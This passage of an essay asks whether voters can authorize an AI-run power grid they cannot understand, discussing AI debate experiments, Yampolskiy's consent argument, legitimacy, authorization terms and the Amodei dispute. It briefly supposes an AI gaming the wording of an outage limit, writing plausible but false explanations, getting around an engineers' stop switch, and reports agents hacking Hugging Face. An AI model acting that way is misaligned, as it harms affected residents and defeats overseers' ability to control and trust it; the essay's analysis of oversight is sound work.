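Coady's *When experts disagree* disputes Goldman's view that agreement without independence adds nothing. One reason to doubt that view is that followers sometimes choose their leader well. If a hundred hospitals each tested several AIs and all settled on the same one, their choice would be evidence in its favour, even though they now all repeat its answers. But this evidence comes from the hospitals' tests, so it exists only if they had something they could test.

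Independence matters less if the second AI is assigned to find fault. Akbir Khan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with questions about short stories. Two copies of the same model argued for different answers in front of a human judge who had not read the story. Judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. An AI that has to attack an explanation can point out an omission that the copy defending it would not mention.

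The judges also had help that voters might lack. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence they could trust. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges and found that debate helped on questions of this kind but had mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

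Two AI models debating each other can also make the same mistake. Engineers had been writing about the dangers of low inertia for years before the Spanish blackout. Two models trained on that literature might both have wrongly assumed that low inertia caused the blackout, and argued only about whether solar or wind power was more to blame. Measurements and simulations, rather than debate, ruled that theory out.

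When rival AIs disagree and nobody can check any of their claims, a layperson may have no good way to choose between them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* similarly argues that a novice who tries to judge which human expert is more reliable will not dependably end up with a better justified opinion. The layperson could still ask each AI to name something that would show its rival to be wrong and that an engineer could look up, such as a temperature reading from the transformer that one of them says was overloaded.

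## Whether a public can authorize an AI-run system it cannot understand

Voters who cannot check an AI's explanations might still approve the AI, much as patients approve operations they could not perform. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, however, thinks nobody can validly agree to advanced AI, because nobody can understand what they would be agreeing to.

### The argument that informed consent is impossible

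Yampolskiy put the argument briefly in September 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. AI companies are experimenting on human beings, he said, and an ethical experiment needs the subjects' consent, but people cannot consent to something that nobody can explain or predict. His book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) defends the claims about explanation and prediction at length. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

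1. Nobody may impose a serious risk on people without their consent.
2. Consent counts only if it is informed.
3. To be informed about a system, a person must understand how it works.
4. No person can understand how an advanced AI works.
5. Therefore nobody can validly consent to an advanced AI, and nobody can authorize anyone to run one.

If this is right, a referendum on AI would be pointless, however honest the campaign.

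Requiring consent for serious risks would rule out a great deal, including driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk of death without their consent. It would also let a single resident veto a chemical plant. Yampolskiy can reply that he has human extinction in mind. A pedestrian's risk is small, and the driver's insurance will pay her or her family, but nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction. This reply is fair, but it limits the argument to AI that could kill everyone, so an AI that can only open switches and start power stations would need a separate argument. Even where extinction is possible, giving each person a veto seems wrong, because AI might also save lives, in which case refusing it puts others at risk. Requiring a very large majority would make more sense, though that would be authorization rather than consent.

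People can also consent while knowing that they are badly informed. Volunteers do this when they join a trial of a drug with unknown side effects, and voters could do the same. But a volunteer knows roughly the worst that can happen, which is her own death, and the harm is mostly limited to her. Yampolskiy thinks advanced AI is so unpredictable that nobody could list even the kinds of harm it might do. If an AI really can act only on the power supply, though, people can list most of the kinds of harm, such as blackouts, damaged equipment, unfair cuts and high bills.

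Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, and scientists still disagree about how these drugs make people unconscious. Yet patients consent to them every day, and hardly anyone thinks their consent is void. This fits Onora O'Neill's account of how much a person must understand to consent. Yampolskiy's side can reasonably reply that anaesthetists know from millions of operations how often something goes wrong, and the drug stays the same. A company may replace its AI model several times a year, and the new one has hardly any record. People don't need to know how something works if they have seen enough of what it does. If they have neither kind of knowledge, they know very little about the risk, and the premise that they must understand the mechanism starts to look reasonable.

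Whether anyone can understand an advanced AI depends on the standard. Yampolskiy calls an AI unexplainable if, for some of its decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The only complete account of what a neural network did is the network itself, whose billions of numbers nobody can take in, so any account short enough to follow leaves something out. This seems true, but by the same standard nobody understands a human operator or the Iberian blackout. The panel left nearly everything that happened on the grid that day out of its 472 pages and still explained why the grid failed. Yampolskiy could answer that the engineers knew what they could safely leave out. With an AI, the omitted part may be what mattered, as it was when Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the one.

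I think the argument fails for a power supply because "understand how it works" changes its meaning on the way.

  

The premise about being informed is plausible if it means knowing what the system may do, what it cannot do and who can stop it. Yampolskiy's evidence shows only that nobody can give a complete account of the mechanism. A voter could know those other things without a complete account, as long as somebody can enforce limits on the AI. If an AI could break out of any limit, nobody could say what it might do, and the argument would be much harder to answer. Limits do sometimes fail. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) mentions a summer 2026 incident in which autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

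### Opacity as a defect of legitimacy

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Abiri objects to opaque AI on grounds other than consent. People more readily accept a decision, even one that goes against them, when the authority gives reasons they can follow. If they cannot tell why a system acted, an accurate decision looks as arbitrary as a mistaken one. Abiri concludes that opacity damages legitimacy however accurate the system is. He sees little difference between an AI that is too complex to follow and one whose details a company keeps secret, because the public lacks reasons either way.

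Abiri uses "legitimacy" as Max Weber did, to mean something people believe, so his claim is partly a prediction. That prediction doesn't always come true. For example, the British jurors who preferred an accurate but unexplained system for diagnosing strokes did not seem to find it arbitrary.

His argument is stronger if legitimacy means a claim on people who disagree. Suppose an AI cuts off power to the same district on three winter nights, and each time this was the best way to protect the grid. A resident asks why it is always her district, and the company tells her that the AI makes the right decision 99% of the time. That figure covers the whole region, but she is asking about her district's share of the outages. She cannot tell whether the AI followed a rule that treats her like everyone else. Abiri cites Ludvig Beckman and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that a decision fails a basic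 test of democratic legitimacy if the authority cannot connect it to facts and rules in a way the people affected can follow.

But Abiri does not demand an explanation of every output. Where that isn't feasible, he would accept what he calls credible substitutes:

- Stable, published principles state what the system is trying to do and what it will not do.
- People get a short letter in plain language when a decision has serious consequences for them.
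- They can contest the decision through a predictable channel and get an answer.

The letters are the riskiest of these, because an AI can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision, and a clerk who writes the letter may know no more than the resident does. A letter would be safer if it stated only facts that someone can look up, such as that a line was overloaded and the district came next on a published list. The right to contest a decision depends least on understanding the AI. A reviewer who finds that the AI cut power to a patient on a ventilator can order the company to restore it and change the list without learning why the AI chose her street.

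Abiri thinks procedures like these can help justify how a company uses its power, but not its having that power. His example is the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. A utility's AI supplier could likewise publish principles, send letters and hear appeals, and it would still need the public's authorization.

### Authorizing terms instead of mechanisms

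Parliaments already authorize work that few voters could explain. British law lets the Bank of England set interest rates to meet the government's goal of 2% inflation. If inflation misses the goal by more than one percentage point, the governor must write a public letter explaining why and what the Bank will do. Voters can see, without understanding the Bank's models, that prices rose by 6% when the goal was 2%.

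A public could authorize an AI-run system in a similar way, by approving the terms on which it runs. The terms would have to cover at least the following:

- The purpose of the system.
- Limits on what the AI may do.
- The people who must answer for it.
- Independent checks on whether it keeps to the limits.
- A date on which the authorization ends.

Under this plan, voters answer questions they can judge. Writing about phone masts, Lotte Asveld argued that lay people are the authorities on which risks they want to take, and how long a district may go without power is a question about which risks to take. The plan also includes much of what Ibo van de Poel wanted in place of individual consent.

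One weakness is that the person who must answer for the AI may have little control over it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An example is an operator who has five seconds to overrule an AI and gets the blame when she doesn't. The terms should therefore name somebody who can decide whether the AI runs at all, such as the head of the company. Even then, the head of a power company might be able to explain only why she trusted the AI, whereas the governor of the Bank of England can explain why the Bank raised rates.

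An AI could also follow the wording of a limit while defeating its purpose. If no district may lose power for more than four hours a month, the AI might cut off the same poor district for three hours and 55 minutes every month. Human managers do this too, and legislators rewrite the rule when they notice, which is one reason to give the authorization an end date.

Limits that only another AI can check are also no use. Some limits are easy to check with ordinary equipment. Engineers can wire a hospital's supply so that the AI has no switch that would cut it off, and meters can record how long each street had no power. Other limits can be written as mathematical statements that a proof checker can verify. Neither method could check a limit such as "the AI must always act in the public interest".

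### Whether the public could take the service back

An end date matters only if the public can live without the system when the date arrives. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that consent of the governed has to continue for as long as the governing body stays in power, and that citizens must be able to revoke it. They are describing authorization rather than each person's consent, but the point still applies. They complain that research on "democratic" AI deals almost entirely with how companies develop a system and rarely with what people can do once it is in use.

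In December 2015, hackers took over the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the switches by hand, and power was back within about six hours. They could restore service without their usual computer controls because the old switches still had manual ones and some employees still knew how to use them. On a newer grid, with more automation and fewer staff, the same attack might have caused a much longer outage.

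Staff can lose skills even if they stay in their jobs. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients. A few months after they got it, they found growths in only 22.4% of patients when working without it. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the fall. But the study suggests that a public might lose the ability to withdraw from an AI-run system much sooner than it expects.

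Retirement alone could leave a region unable to refuse an AI-run grid. Suppose a power company has 60 trained operators and needs 40 to run the grid without AI. If 10% leave each year and the company replaces none of them, it has 54 after one year and about 39 after four (60 × 0.9<sup>4</sup>). A vote on renewal in the fifth year would come too late. To keep the choice open, the company would have to go on hiring and training operators, and let them run the grid regularly. This would use up some of the money the AI saves, and a utility will probably object to paying people to do a job the AI does better. But without those people, the public could vote against renewal and still have to keep the AI.

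Some AI-run systems may be impossible to return fully to human control. If an AI lets a grid run with much smaller safety margins, new factories and homes will come to depend on the extra capacity, and human operators could not supply all of them if the AI were withdrawn. Austrians could give up a finished nuclear plant partly because they had other sources of power. Voters deciding on an AI-run grid may not have such an alternative later, and they ought to know this before the first vote.

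Between votes, residents need a way to report problems. Dai and colleagues propose that anyone affected by an AI should be able to report a bad experience to a body that looks for patterns across the reports and acts on them. Their model is the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. Analysis of its reports helped show that a heart problem after Covid vaccination occurred mostly in younger men, a pattern individual doctors could not have seen from their own cases.

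An AI-run power grid might receive 200 reports of harmful power cuts in a year, 24 of them from a district with 5% of the homes. If reports came in independently and at the same rate per home everywhere, the district would average ten, and 24 or more would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 years. The pattern would be a good reason to investigate, and people could notice it without understanding the AI. It would not prove that the AI is unfair, because people in some districts complain more readily than others.

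However, a report does not revoke a system's authorization. Dai and colleagues contrast the vaccine system with an American database of complaints about banks, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. They know of no enforcement or new law that came from studying those complaints together. They also warn that a company that collects reports on its own AI may choose to ignore them. An outside body could not ignore them so easily if the terms of authorization required it to publish the results and let it suspend the AI.

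### Two ballot questions

The regional government that wants to let an AI run the power supply could put the question in very different ways. A short version might be: "Should the power company use an AI co-pilot to keep our electricity safe, reliable and affordable?" A longer version could ask whether the power company may let an AI run the supply until the end of 2031 on these terms:

1. The AI must keep the supply within the existing legal limits for frequency and voltage, at the lowest cost it can.
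2. In a shortage it must follow a published order for cutting off districts. Hospitals come last, and no district may lose power for more than four hours in a month.
3. The head of the company must explain every cut that affects more than 1,000 homes in public within 30 days, and the regional parliament can remove her.
4. Engineers whom the regulator pays must have full records and be able to stop the AI.
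5. The company must keep enough operators to run the grid without the AI, and they must do so for one week every three months.
6. The authorization ends in 2031 unless voters renew it. If the answer now is no, human operators stay in charge.

| What a voter might want to know | Question with "co-pilot" | Question with terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which homes lose power | A person, it seems, which may be false | The AI, following a published order |
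| How much a district can lose in a shortage | Nothing | Four hours a month |
| Who answers for a mistake | Nothing | The head of the company |
| Who can stop the AI | The captain, whoever that is | The regulator's engineers |
| Whether the region can change its mind | Nothing | Yes, with operators ready to take over |
| How likely a blackout is | Nothing | Nothing |
| How the AI works | A hint, possibly misleading | Nothing |

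A voter who reads the short question can judge little except whether she wants safe, reliable and affordable electricity, which nearly everyone does. The longer question lets her judge whether four hours is too long, whether her district comes too early in the order, and whether she trusts the regulator, any of which could change her vote. In 2031 she could also compare the terms with what happened, which she could not do with "co-pilot".

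The longer question has faults too. It doesn't give the chance of a blackout, so the leaflet would have to include a figure, and she would have to decide whether to believe whoever worked it out. It also combines six terms in one vote, so someone who likes five but hates the four-hour limit has to accept or reject them all, as Austrians did when one question covered both a reactor and a policy. Whoever drafts the terms has a lot of influence, and the utility's lawyers would probably offer to help draft them. A citizens' panel could review the draft before the vote and publish its objections.

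The terms may also be unenforceable. A voter cannot tell from the ballot whether the engineers could stop the AI, so she depends on people who have tested it. If the AI could get around their switch, she would have approved limits that did not exist, and she would be in much the same position as the Louisiana communities that accepted a "chemical facility".

If the longer question passed, a resident who voted no would still live under the AI, but she could see what the majority had and had not allowed. If the AI then cut off her district for five hours, she could show that the company had exceeded its authorization. She could not show this if the short question had passed instead.

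### Demands for a public mandate

Several groups want the public to decide about the development of advanced AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that companies could build superintelligence safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose work helped make modern AI possible.

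The statement doesn't explain how anyone would measure buy-in. A favorable poll might count, even after a long advertising campaign, but it would show acceptance rather than authorization. The proposed ban would mainly reverse the default when nobody asks the public. Companies may now build more powerful AI unless someone forbids it, but under the ban they could not build superintelligence until the public had agreed.

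In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They wrote the essay in response to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who called on 12 September 2026 for AI models to improve more slowly, and to his rivals Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who agreed with him. Landemore and Tang think the AI race will continue anyway, because the United States and China each fear that the other will take the lead.

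They compare the race to a "stag hunt", a game theory problem that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their places, but any one can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only if he doubts the others. Suppose a share of the stag is worth four times as much as a hare. With one partner, a hunter should stay if he thinks the partner is more than 25% likely to stay. With five partners who decide independently, he needs each of them to be at least 76% likely to stay (0.76<sup>5</sup> is about 0.25). A slowdown among many companies and countries therefore requires much more confidence in each participant than one between two.

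Landemore and Tang conclude that the rivals need assurance rather than force, which means independent verification and a witness everyone believes. Evaluators brought in by the companies and using the companies' own definitions of risk would not reassure a foreign government. An independent assembly might do better. But this is mostly a reason to think rivals would trust an assembly, and it doesn't show that the assembly could speak for the public. Cristina Lafont's objection to citizens' panels is most serious here, because a few hundred people would speak for eight billion, almost none of whom would have heard the same evidence, and no world parliament exists to accept or reject the result. The assembly could still recommend terms for elected governments to adopt.

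### The dispute over Amodei's remarks

In a November 2025 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He gave this discomfort as a reason to regulate AI. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected Amodei and Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," as quoted in Rogelberg (2026), *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*.

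The argument resumed a year later. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. They reason that once an AI prevents disasters better than any person, refusing would be irrational or even unethical. Mills cited a February interview in which Amodei favoured letting AI take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and also noted his view that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang had spoken against giving up control.

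Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that he compared the issue to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it were more efficient. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times reports that he did not address his earlier remarks.

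The distinction is useful, but running a power supply involves both tasks and governing. Keeping the frequency steady is a task. Choosing which district loses power in a shortage is closer to governing, because it distributes a burden among people who disagree about who should bear it. A power supply is also "life-critical", so his February remark seems to favour handing it over to AI. He could consistently say that elected people should set the order in which districts lose power and the AI should carry it out, which is roughly the arrangement in the longer ballot question.

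Amodei also said that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors, without saying where to set them. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Both sides' positions would be easier to judge if they specified what a company would have to stop doing and who could make it stop. Voters can't learn this from the phrases "human control" or "legitimate democratic processes."

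In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that a legitimate process would begin by giving the public a say in whether to build such AI at all, while companies ask people only how they would adjust it. In February Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to the document that guides Claude's behaviour, but he would not do it yet because legislation is so slow. In September he favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, which he expected to take years. Since he also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2027, the oversight might come after the most important decisions.

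Lovely is right that nobody voted for superhuman AI. His claim that no public would vote for it is a guess, and polls leave the question open, since people in them accept superhuman AI if it is proven safe. He also asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who developed nuclear weapons and was merely open to letting governments have a say. The comparison makes private control look absurd, but the governments that developed nuclear weapons hardly consulted their publics either, so putting a company under government control would not by itself give the public a say.

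In *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, Bolt (2026) presents Amodei as explaining why voters should not decide AI's future. Amodei did not make that argument in his 2025 answer to Cooper or his November 2026 post. In both, he wanted elected governments to have more control over AI, which is compatible with thinking that voters should not decide each question directly.

### Whether elected governments are enough

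Many people would say that democracies normally authorize technologies the public doesn't understand. Parliaments authorize medicines, aircraft and power stations by setting up regulators, not by holding a referendum on each one. Legislators can question experts for months, attach detailed terms and amend them the following year, whereas a ballot question can't be changed once it is printed. Voters can also remove a government that gets it wrong, which they can't do with a citizens' assembly.

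This case is strong for an AI-run power supply. A regional parliament could pass the six terms as a law after a public debate, and that would authorize the company just as much as a referendum would. The parliament would probably write better terms, too. But it would have to pass the law rather than rely on the company's old licence.

The case is weaker for advanced AI in general, because a legislature can have the power to decide without using it. CBS News reported in November 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety. Rogelberg found in February 2026 that there were still no federal rules on AI safety, though 38 states had adopted their own measures. Leaving companies alone is sometimes a choice, as when a legislature debates a bill and rejects it. But legislators may also do nothing because they are busy, divided or unaware,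 so O'Neill's warning about reading agreement into people's silence applies to them too.

A legislature may also never face a single moment when it has to choose. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that in five, ten or twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, even though nothing dramatic will have happened. A legislature could approve one useful system after another and find that it had handed over most of the economy without ever voting to do so.

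Elected governments cannot speak for the foreigners whom a very powerful AI might harm, just as they cannot for those whom nuclear weapons might harm. Governments usually address this by making agreements with each other, and Amodei's joint oversight would be one such agreement.

His remaining complaint is that legislatures are too slow. Whether that favours the companies or the public depends on what the law allows in the meantime. A slow parliament leaves the decisions to companies if they may do anything it has not yet forbidden. But if an AI may not take over a public service until parliament has approved the terms, the old operators stay in charge during the delay, and the company has a good reason to explain its plans clearly.
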